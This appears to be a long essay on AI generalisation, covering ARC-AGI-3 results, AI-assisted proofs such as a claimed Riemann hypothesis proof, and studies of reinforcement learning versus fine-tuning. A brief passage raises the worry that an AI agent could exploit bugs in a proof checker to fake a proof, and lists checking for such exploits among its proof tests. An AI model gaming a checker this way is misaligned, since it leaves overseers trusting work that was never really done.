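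ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score on the semi-private games was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. When the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", it still scored 96.7% with the adapter, against 35.2% without. At that setting, Astra does little private reasoning that the adapter could preserve, so most of the gain presumably came from better access to what had happened earlier in the game.

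TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly warned against comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra got that score using the Provider Adapter, while Sol used the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. But the headline goes too far. Unlike the hand-built harness in the Duke test, which contained people's ideas about how to win a particular game, the adapter only lets Astra keep and reuse its own ideas. The human testers could remember their own reasoning too. The adapter score therefore seems the fairer measure of whether a system can work out an unfamiliar game, though the Standard score shows that Astra was much less reliable when it had to choose what to write down.

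### What Astra did in the games

Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand it made up as it went along. In the game s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms of adjustable length, one of its plans was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. Other notes recorded what each control did and where it was on the board. In wa30, Astra kept track of the turn number, its character's position and direction, and whether the character was carrying anything.

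These notes suggest that Astra had a working model of each game. A player can use a list of controls and their effects to plan a sequence of moves it has never tried, whereas a record such as "I clicked here and the bar grew" describes only one event. Claude Opus 5 had already done something similar in July. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. It also solved five games that no AI system had solved before, four of them at or above human level.

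With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer. The Foundation had expected that AI systems would still need more exploration than people even after they could complete the games. Instead, the leading models now tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. The comparison slightly disadvantages Astra, because the baseline excludes everyone who failed to finish the level.

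In a separate setup called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and the patrols, and one more to check its predictions against what happened on the board. The human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

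Astra used few actions, but it cost much more than human testers did. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. A human tester cost the Foundation about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each win.

### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, in November 2026. The table shows how scores on the semi-private games changed over the year.

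| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 70.3% | 100% |

The last three Standard scores are less certain than the rest. They come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the Foundation announced on 4 December. The Foundation's own list mixes scores from the two harnesses in one column. It shows 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but this is presumably the Provider Adapter score, since the Standard score was 81.2%.

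The change of baseline may have raised the later scores somewhat, but it can't explain much of the increase. For the new definition alone to turn 0.4% into 81%, the median player would have had to take about 14 times as many actions as the second-best player.

The December announcement also covered the competition, in which systems must run offline on limited hardware. ARC-AGI-3 entries had one graphics processor and nine hours. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%. Yi-Chia Chen's team, Fields Model, finished 1.40 points behind, according to its press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Chen also won the ARC-AGI-2 competition with 91.25%, up from a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier.

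To test the commercial models, the Foundation has to send the semi-private games to the companies' servers, so in principle a company could see them. The competition results help to rule out this worry, because entrants never see the private games and their systems run without an internet connection. Recall of those particular games therefore can't explain a competition score above 70%.

Practice on games of the same kind is harder to rule out. In Chollet's terms, the hidden games are new to the system, but its developers have known since the 2025 preview what sort of games to expect. They have 25 public examples and can make more. The competition entrants designed their systems for this test, and outsiders can't tell how much practice the commercial models had. Even so, each hidden game has its own rules, which a player has to discover. General practice at exploring grid games would make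 this easier but wouldn't reveal the rules. The scores are therefore strong evidence that the best systems can work out new rules within a known type of game, but weaker evidence about types of task that nobody prepared them for.

### A more sceptical test

Hector Zenil's research group judged language models much less favourably based on SuperARC, a test it released in 2025 and later published in *Nature Communications*. In the test, a model receives a sequence of numbers or binary digits and has to continue it or write a program that produces it.

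For the sequence 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, one correct program squares the whole numbers in turn. Another simply prints those five numbers. Both reproduce the data, but only the first gives the next number, 36. SuperARC therefore gives more credit to programs that compress the sequence. The ideal is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity,

$$K(s) = \min\{\,|p| : U(p) = s\,\},$$

which is the length of the shortest program *p* that makes a universal computer *U* output the sequence *s*. This is close to Freeborn's requirement that a hypothesis take up less room than the data it explains.

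Zenil's group found that the models often resorted to printing the sequence, and that newer versions were not reliably better than older ones. The group concluded that the models' progress came mainly from memorising more training data. The group's own method, which searches for short programs that could have generated the data, did better on short binary sequences.

This comparison has limits. The group's method uses a catalogue of the outputs of enormous numbers of tiny programs, so it too succeeds on very short sequences partly by looking up answers. Printing the sequence is also sometimes the right answer, because a random sequence has no shorter description. The first version of the test covered models from early 2025, when the best systems scored about 3% on ARC-AGI-2, so its results don't carry over to the models that later mastered ARC-AGI-3.

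SuperARC tests whether a system can infer a rule from a fixed sequence, which ARC-AGI-3 does not. In ARC-AGI-3's games, a player who is unsure between two theories can press a button and see which one is right. A fixed sequence doesn't allow such experiments, and neither do many scientific problems. Astronomers, for example, can't rearrange the stars to test a theory. A system could be good at finding rules by experiment and still be poor at inferring them from a fixed set of observations.

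### What closed games leave out

The ARC Prize Foundation describes Astra's results as meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra is an artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the foundation said that a perfect score would not prove that a system meets this definition.

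Its main reason is that the games have a narrow format, with deterministic mechanics and fixed goals. In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player can learn what a button does from a single careful trial. One trial shows much less when a shop lowers a price and sales rise, because the cause may have been the price, the weather or a competitor running out of stock. The games also signal when a level is complete, whereas a person who asks for a better filing system may not know what would count as finished, and may change their mind after seeing the first attempt.

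The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, some of its tasks will require the system to come up with new ideas rather than apply known ones.

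## Have AI systems found anything that was not already known?

A model can't have memorised the answer to an open mathematical problem, because nobody knows it, whereas ARC-AGI's designers know the rules of every hidden game. An open problem works as a test only if nobody has already solved it, which can be surprisingly hard to establish.

### Ten "unsolved" problems with published solutions

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only means that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the literature and found papers Bloom had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

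The search was useful, since a paper may state the same problem in quite different words. But GPT-5 had retrieved the answers, from the web instead of its weights. People use "new result" for at least four things:

- **A found reference.** The answer already exists, and the system locates it.
- **A known method applied to a new case.** A student who has seen the proof that √2 is not a fraction can adapt it to √3.
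- **A new combination of methods.** In 1837, Pierre Wantzel used the algebra of equations to settle an ancient question in geometry, by showing that a ruler and compass can't trisect every angle.
- **A new concept.** Évariste Galois explained which equations a formula can solve by studying what are now called groups, and mathematicians have used groups ever since.

The boundaries are blurry, and it can take years to decide where a proof belongs.

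### Erdős Problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, as with 6, 10 and 15. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured in the 1960s that if every member of a primitive set *A* is at least *x*, then

$$\sum_{a \in A} \frac{1}{a \log a} \leq 1 + \text{an error that vanishes as } x \text{ grows}.$$

The best earlier limit, by the number theorist Jared Lichtman, was about 1.40. In April 2026, Liam Price, an amateur, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, which produced a proof.

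In simplified form, the proof depends on a random walk. Let $\Lambda(q)$ be $\log p$ if *q* is a power of a prime *p*, and 0 otherwise. Adding up $\Lambda(q)$ over the divisors *q* of a number *n* gives $\log n$, so the fractions $\Lambda(q)/\log n$ add up to 1 and can serve as probabilities. The walk moves from *n* to *n*/*q* with probability $\Lambda(q)/\log n$. From 12, it goes to 4 with probability 0.44, and to 6 or 3 with probability 0.28 each.

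Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. With a suitable random starting point, the chance that it visits a large number *a* is about $1/(a \log a)$. The chances for all members of the set therefore can't add up to much more than 1, as the conjecture requires.

Number theorists have used $\Lambda$ since the nineteenth century, and random walks of this kind are also standard, so the proof combined known methods in a new way. Price's contribution was to choose the problem and put it to the model. Lichtman and Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, both studied the proof. Lichtman found the model's write-up poor, and experts had to extract the idea from it, but he compared the approach to a good chess opening that people had overlooked out of habit. Tao thought the link between divisors and random processes could be useful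 well beyond this problem.

### First Proof and FrontierMath Erdős

Individual successes don't show how often a system fails. To address this, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, released First Proof in February 2026, a set of ten questions from their own unpublished research. They had already proved the answers but kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions. The questions were therefore new to the models, although the mathematicians had chosen ones with fairly short proofs.

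OpenAI thought five of its internal model's answers to the ten questions were probably correct, having dropped a sixth after an expert objected. Its staff offered no proof ideas, but they sometimes picked the best of several attempts and asked the model to expand arguments that experts had found too brief. Most of the experts Google consulted judged that Google DeepMind's Aletheia had solved six of the ten, though they disagreed about one. These results were modest by the standards of late 2026 and most likely came from applying known methods to new cases. They are still good evidence of generalisation, because the questions were fixed in advance.

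Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set uses 68 problems that were open when Epoch chose them, and separates what a model solves on a fixed budget from what models have solved across all attempts. The distinction matters a great deal for problems this hard. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in any one attempt. One attempt at each would solve one or two of them on average, but after 50 independent attempts the expected number is

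$$68 \times \left(1 - 0.98^{50}\right) \approx 43.$$

The fixed-budget figure is better for comparing models. The total across all attempts shows what people can achieve if they have the resources to keep trying.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. If *u* is the fluid's velocity, *p* its pressure and *f* an outside force,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0,$$

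where $\nu$ measures how sticky the fluid is. Setting $\nu$ to zero gives the Euler equations. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that an internal system had solved the problem. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens of text. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the result into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

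People chose the problem, and they had a hint about which one to choose. OpenAI started the work after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem. It is useful to know that a problem is ready to be solved. Hairer said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that mathematicians had expected this Millennium problem to be the next one solved.

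Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that OpenAI's 166-page proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof doesn't correspond to its written proof. If the Lean proof is valid, it still supports the theorem, but it doesn't check the written argument.

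OpenAI's result allows an outside force, as the official problem does. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid blows up with no outside force. They relied heavily on AI and included a Lean version. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that their proof follows one of the expected routes, which is to compute an approximate solution that repeats its shape at ever smaller scales and then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. On that description, it is a known method applied to a new and very hard case. Tao considers the paper technically readable but in need of a proper write-up. Their companion proof for the Euler equations, written with Matei Coiculescu, is further along and already readable.

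### OpenAI's October manuscripts

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Torres's summary, *Quanta* counted 377 results, most of which came from a single prompt each. People therefore contributed little to those results beyond choosing the problem.

It is too early to treat the release as 377 discoveries. In a post of 12 November, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof:

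1. Does the formal statement match the problem as mathematicians understand it?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not a subtly different one?
4. Does it exploit a bug in Lean?

According to Torres, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the tests for the last two questions on many of the October results. Even a proof that passes all four tests may not be new, because Lean doesn't check whether someone has already published the theorem. That requires a literature search, as the episode with the ten Erdős problems showed. The release presumably contains results of varying quality, and experts will have to assess each one.

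### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Let $\pi(x)$ be the number of primes up to *x*, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ a smooth estimate that goes back to Gauss. If the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* from 2,657 upwards

$$|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi}.$$

Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that there are 78,498 primes below one million, while the estimate is about 78,627. The error is 129, and the formula allows up to 550. Computers can confirm this bound for particular numbers, but showing that it holds for all numbers requires a proof.

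Claude had produced a related result in August 2026. Its paper, Claude (2026), combines the explicit formula, a standard link between the primes and the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, with Sylvester's law of inertia, a nineteenth-century theorem about matrices. The paper credits the model with the argument and Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. According to Anthropic, the result was an unintended by-product of a request to tackle the Riemann hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* stressed at the time that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

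On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which covers a family of functions like the zeta function. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof meets all four of Buzzard's criteria. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and experts had vetted it there. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

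Using several checkers was sensible. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people worried an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. He had just finished a checker with its own formal proof of correctness, and it accepted the Riemann proof. An error now seems very unlikely. The Clay Institute's rules still require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years before it considers a prize, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

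**How the proof works, as far as anyone can tell.** The starting point is a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov about a simpler relative of the problem, which concerns how many solutions an equation has in a finite number system. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and he made it zero several times over at each one, in the way that $(x-3)^2$ is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If there are *N* solutions and each counts *m* times, then

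$$N \leq \frac{D}{m}.$$

More repeats therefore give a tighter limit. Creating the repeats requires calculus, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Each transformation plays a similar role to one repeated zero.

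Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student. By his own account, he had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified setting, and he directed Claude to the right version of the full problem. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him, and he is not yet expert in some of the mathematics it used.

Alpöge's account is the main evidence about who did what, and there is no comparison run in which someone else directed Claude. In the blog post *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Persiflage (2026) can't tell how much of Alpöge's record reflects skill with AI and how much reflects better models and more computing power, but assumes that both matter. The process was very different from sending one prompt, and it doesn't show that Claude could have proved the theorem if an amateur had asked.

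### Is the Riemann proof a new combination or a new concept?

Before the proof appeared, Tao said mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis because they were fairly sure that solving it would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The evidence so far points to a new connection. Tao's first impression was that the proof makes full use of recent work in arithmetic geometry and in the Langlands programme, a large network of links between number theory and other fields. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told *Quanta* that it uses most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

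That is a new combination of methods on a very large scale. It also took a great deal of recall, since Claude had to know all those theorems before it could combine them. But no document contained the combination, and experts had searched for one for generations. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that only the month before, Tao had suggested people and AI might manage it by 2050. This result makes it very hard to maintain that language models can only repeat their training data.

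It is not yet clear whether the proof also contains a new concept. The substitute for repeated zeros may be one, but it will count as one only when other people understand it well enough to use it elsewhere. According to Datta, one team has already compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of its original length. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that some leading mathematicians are starting to follow the proof.

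The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects other objections, about how the result came about. Maksym Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about why something is true, which this proof doesn't explain, and Brian Conrad called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. These are fair criticisms of the proof as mathematics, but they don't affect whether the system found something new.

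Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, told reporters that machines are far better at solving problems than at posing them, according to HK01's *黎曼猜想迎突破 丘成桐稱震動全世界*. He said that the questions they raise are not yet very important, and that asking good questions takes more creativity. In all the cases above, people supplied the problem, and most of the famous problems had been open for decades. The closest thing to an exception is Claude's August paper, where the model proved something it had not been asked for. Nobody has a good test of the ability to pose good problems yet, although ARC-AGI-4 may include tasks that call for new ideas.

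### Why mathematics may flatter AI systems

An AI system's ability to generate ideas is much more useful when the ideas are easy to check. Suppose a system produces a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts. After 10,000 attempts it will have about ten correct proofs, and the proof-checking program Lean can pick them out overnight. If a system proposed treatments for a disease with the same success rate, about ten of its 10,000 proposals would work, but nobody could run 10,000 clinical trials to find them.

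Automatic checking also helps during training by giving developers an unlimited supply of practice problems for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A model may therefore be much better at proofs than at work where the only feedback is a client's opinion six months later. Open problems in mathematics are also stated exactly, whereas with most problems in business or politics, much of the work is deciding what the question is.

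There is also a selection effect, because companies announce the problems their systems solve and rarely list those they fail to solve. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that the Riemann hypothesis largely avoids this problem because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. In the same passage, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the same methods should work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI itself.

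That would be a large category, including much of programming and a good deal of engineering. But it leaves out work in which the test is slow, expensive or a matter of judgement, and success in mathematics is weak evidence about such work. Understanding AI suggests that a model might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Defector similarly distinguishes deductive fields from those that depend on experiment. It mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure proves little, particularly on a problem physicists have been unable to solve for most of a century. But even if the attempt had produced a consistent theory, only an experiment could have shown whether it described the universe.

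## What widens the range of situations a system can handle?

When a system fails at something unfamiliar, its developers can train it on more varied material, reward it for correct answers, give it more time on each problem, or let it learn while people are using it. The newest systems combine several of these methods, so their scores can't show how much each method contributes. Most of the evidence comes from smaller models that researchers trained themselves.

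### More varied training data

The more kinds of task a network trains on, the more likely it is to learn one general method, because that takes less room than a separate solution for every kind of task. A rule likewise takes less room than a list of its cases.

Allan Raventós and colleagues tested this in 2023 on small versions of the type of network behind language models. Each task had its own hidden list of numbers, *w*, and the network saw several examples of

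$$y = w \cdot x + \text{noise}$$

before it had to predict *y* for a new *x*. It could compare the examples with the tasks it had stored from training, or it could estimate *w* from the examples alone, as a statistician would. Networks that had trained on few tasks did the first and performed badly when *w* was new. Above a certain number of training tasks, they switched to something close to the statistician's method and could solve new tasks too.

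The variety of training data can matter more than the quantity. OpenAI's image model CLIP handled sketches and odd photographs unusually well, and in 2022 Alex Fang and colleagues tested five possible reasons. The diversity of the training images explained most of the advantage, while the size of the collection and the use of captions contributed little.

The main objection is that new data may extend what a system covers without improving how it handles anything beyond that. Mynavi News recounts an example from a textbook by François Chollet and Matthew Watson. For some months after its release, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilograms of steel and 1 kilogram of feathers weigh the same, because the web is full of the trick question in which the weights are equal. Adding the altered question to the training data would fix that answer, but perhaps no others. Raventós's result shows that variety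 in the training data can sometimes do more than fix individual answers, by changing the method a network uses. But all his new tasks had the same form as the old ones, so the experiment doesn't show that variety helps with a new kind of task.

### Imitation or reward

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate sample answers, while reinforcement learning only requires it to reach a correct result, which makes it less likely to copy the details of a particular solution.

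Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained a model under one rule and tested it under another. In their card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a king, two twos and an ace, (10 + 2) × 2 × 1 works in training, but the test needs a different solution, for example 13 × 2 − 2 × 1. In a navigation task, the model gave compass directions in training and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The researchers also changed what the model saw, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. The table gives the success rates on the changed versions.

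| What changed | Before either method | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values (text) | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values (pictures) | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions (text) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions (pictures) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Colour of the suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| City | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The rows for directions count single steps, not whole routes. A score of 1.3% is worse than guessing, so the fine-tuned model presumably kept giving compass directions.

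The paper's title is too simple, though. After reinforcement learning, the model still failed about 85% of hands with new card values. Much of the gain also depended on a program that checked each attempt and let the model try again. The improvement was 6.0 percentage points with ten checked attempts per hand, but only 0.5 with one. Reinforcement learning didn't work without some fine-tuning first, because the original model gave rambling answers that the checker couldn't reward. After too much fine-tuning, however, the model kept using the old rule, and reinforcement learning couldn't correct this. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to the training examples for the cause of the difference, and proposes filtering them so that fine-tuned models generalise better.

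### Does reinforcement learning only make a model more consistent?

A higher score after reinforcement learning can mean that the model solves problems it couldn't solve before, or that it more often produces a solution it used to find only now and then. Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, then for that problem

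$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems, which a base model solves with probabilities of 30% and 1%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average chance of solving a problem in one attempt (pass@1) has risen from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%, while the trained model's is 50%. Training has made the model more useful but narrowed the range of problems it can solve.

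Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when each had one attempt per problem (*k* = 1). The base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. The researchers read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 school problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them.

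Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, only improved abilities the base model already had. Distillation, which is fine-tuning on the written reasoning of a stronger model, raised the results for every number of attempts per problem they tested. They left open whether much longer training or interaction with an environment would let reinforcement learning produce new abilities.

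The evidence for these crossovers is weaker than it first looked. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) re-examined nine public models and found that only one crossover passed a suitable statistical test, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of comparisons. Limits on answer length also distorted the results, because base models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its answers and its trained version in 12.2%. The same pair showed no crossover at 8,000 tokens, a doubtful one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

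Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new competition problems with the highest limit. Two models with 1.5 billion weights fell behind their base model, but two with 7 billion did not. The losses came from a small number of problems. For example, one base model solved each of two problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. About 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve ended up like the second, with the trained model repeating the same wrong answer. Other hard problems became several times easier, so reinforcement learning helped with hard problems on average.

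Pass@k also can't prove that an ability is new. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning lost 6.3% of the problems a base model could solve and added 5.4% that it could not. But a base model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts has only a 2.5% chance of solving it within 256, so the base model may have been able to solve some of the added problems given more attempts. Language models give almost any text at least a tiny probability, so with enough attempts they could produce nearly any solution. If training raises the chance of success from one in a billion to one in two, I'd call that a new ability, even if the base model could also succeed given a billion attempts.

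### New combinations of old skills

Other researchers avoid this problem by teaching a model a known set of skills and then testing combinations of them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, a 2026 ICLR conference paper, Yuan, Chen and colleagues first taught a model individual operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning on problems that combined two operations. The model learned to solve new combinations, including longer ones than it had practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions did not have this effect. Zhao and colleagues' small models had failed at a similar task, applying two familiar letter operations in a new combination.

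*Composition-RL* (2026) found something similar in mathematics. It trained models on pairs of problems in which the answer to the first became an input to the second, then tested them on chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights solved 69% of the chains after training on pairs, compared with 40% after training on single problems. For the largest model, with 30 billion weights, the figures were 78% and 58%.

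Other experiments found no such benefit. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that needed both, and scored near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports no improvement on problems that combined skills unless the earlier fine-tuning had included some of these problems, even though the model had each skill separately.

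Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a convincing way to reconcile these results, which is that reinforcement learning needs an occasional complete success to build on. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at a problem, and training adjusts the weights according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for attempt *i*, $\bar r$ is the average for the group and $\sigma_r$ is the spread. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Suppose the chance of a complete solution is one in a million. Eight attempts at each of 1,000 problems will give 0.008 successes on average, so training has nothing to strengthen. If a few worked examples raise the chance to one in a hundred, the same attempts give 80 successes. Qu found this kind of difference in practice. Models that could reliably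 carry out every step sometimes failed to learn the combination, but a modest number of worked combinations made large gains possible.

How much reinforcement learning adds also depends on the training that came before it. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it directly followed pretraining, but it mainly sharpened models that had already been trained on solutions to the same questions.

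Systems that use tools may benefit more, because they can gather information between steps. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that scored higher with the best of two attempts than its base model did with the best of sixteen. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 questions that require searches in sequence, such as finding the nationality of a certain film's director. With 64 attempts at each question, the base agent solved 77 and the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. The trained agent solved five questions that the base agent missed, and missed one that the base agent solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by luck about one time in five. The comparison with an agent trained to imitate expert searches on the same training problems is stronger evidence. The imitator solved only 73 questions,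 and the agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine of the ten on which the two differed.

### More work on each problem

After training, a model can also reason for longer about a problem, which lets it write down intermediate results, notice mistakes and try another approach. In the chess study by Pleiss and colleagues, more reasoning improved GPT-5's moves in both familiar and unfamiliar positions. But length is a poor measure of useful reasoning. Chollet and colleagues mention an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

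The ARC Prize organisers called the refinement loop the main theme of 2025. In this loop, the system proposes a solution, tests it and uses the result to propose a better one. ARC-AGI puzzles suit this method because they come with examples. The system can write a program that turns each input grid into its output, run it on the examples, check which cells are wrong and revise the program. Eric Pang's version also saved useful pieces of program in a library, so that it could start from them on later puzzles. Jeremy Berman's version wrote instructions in ordinary English instead of code.

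Chollet and colleagues checked a loop that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. The loop raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% without changing its weights. The cost per puzzle rose about 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31.

Like reinforcement learning, these loops can only improve on ideas the model proposes. They also need a reliable test. Even in ARC-AGI, where a typical puzzle has three examples, a program can fit all three and still follow the wrong rule. The loops Chollet and colleagues saw in 2025 were specific to one field, so people had already decided what to test and how to feed the result back.

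### Learning during use

In 2025, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, using facts about invented things, which a model couldn't have seen before. If a text says that daxes are bigger than wugs, for example, the model should be able to work out that wugs are smaller than daxes. Models generally drew such conclusions better when the facts were in the prompt than after fine-tuning on the same facts, though not in every test. The researchers then had a model draw conclusions from the facts in its prompt and added those conclusions to the fine-tuning data, which made fine-tuning work better.

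Having the right material in the prompt isn't always enough. According to *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), a model given examples of separate skills must also recognise that a question combines them and match each skill to the right step.

Test-time training changes a model's weights for a single problem. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues used the examples in an ARC puzzle as a small training set. They hid one example, trained the model to predict it from the others, and repeated this with each example and with rotated or recoloured copies. With this step, the model was up to six times as accurate on some puzzle sets as it was without it. The winning ARC-AGI-2 entry of 2025 also used test-time training.

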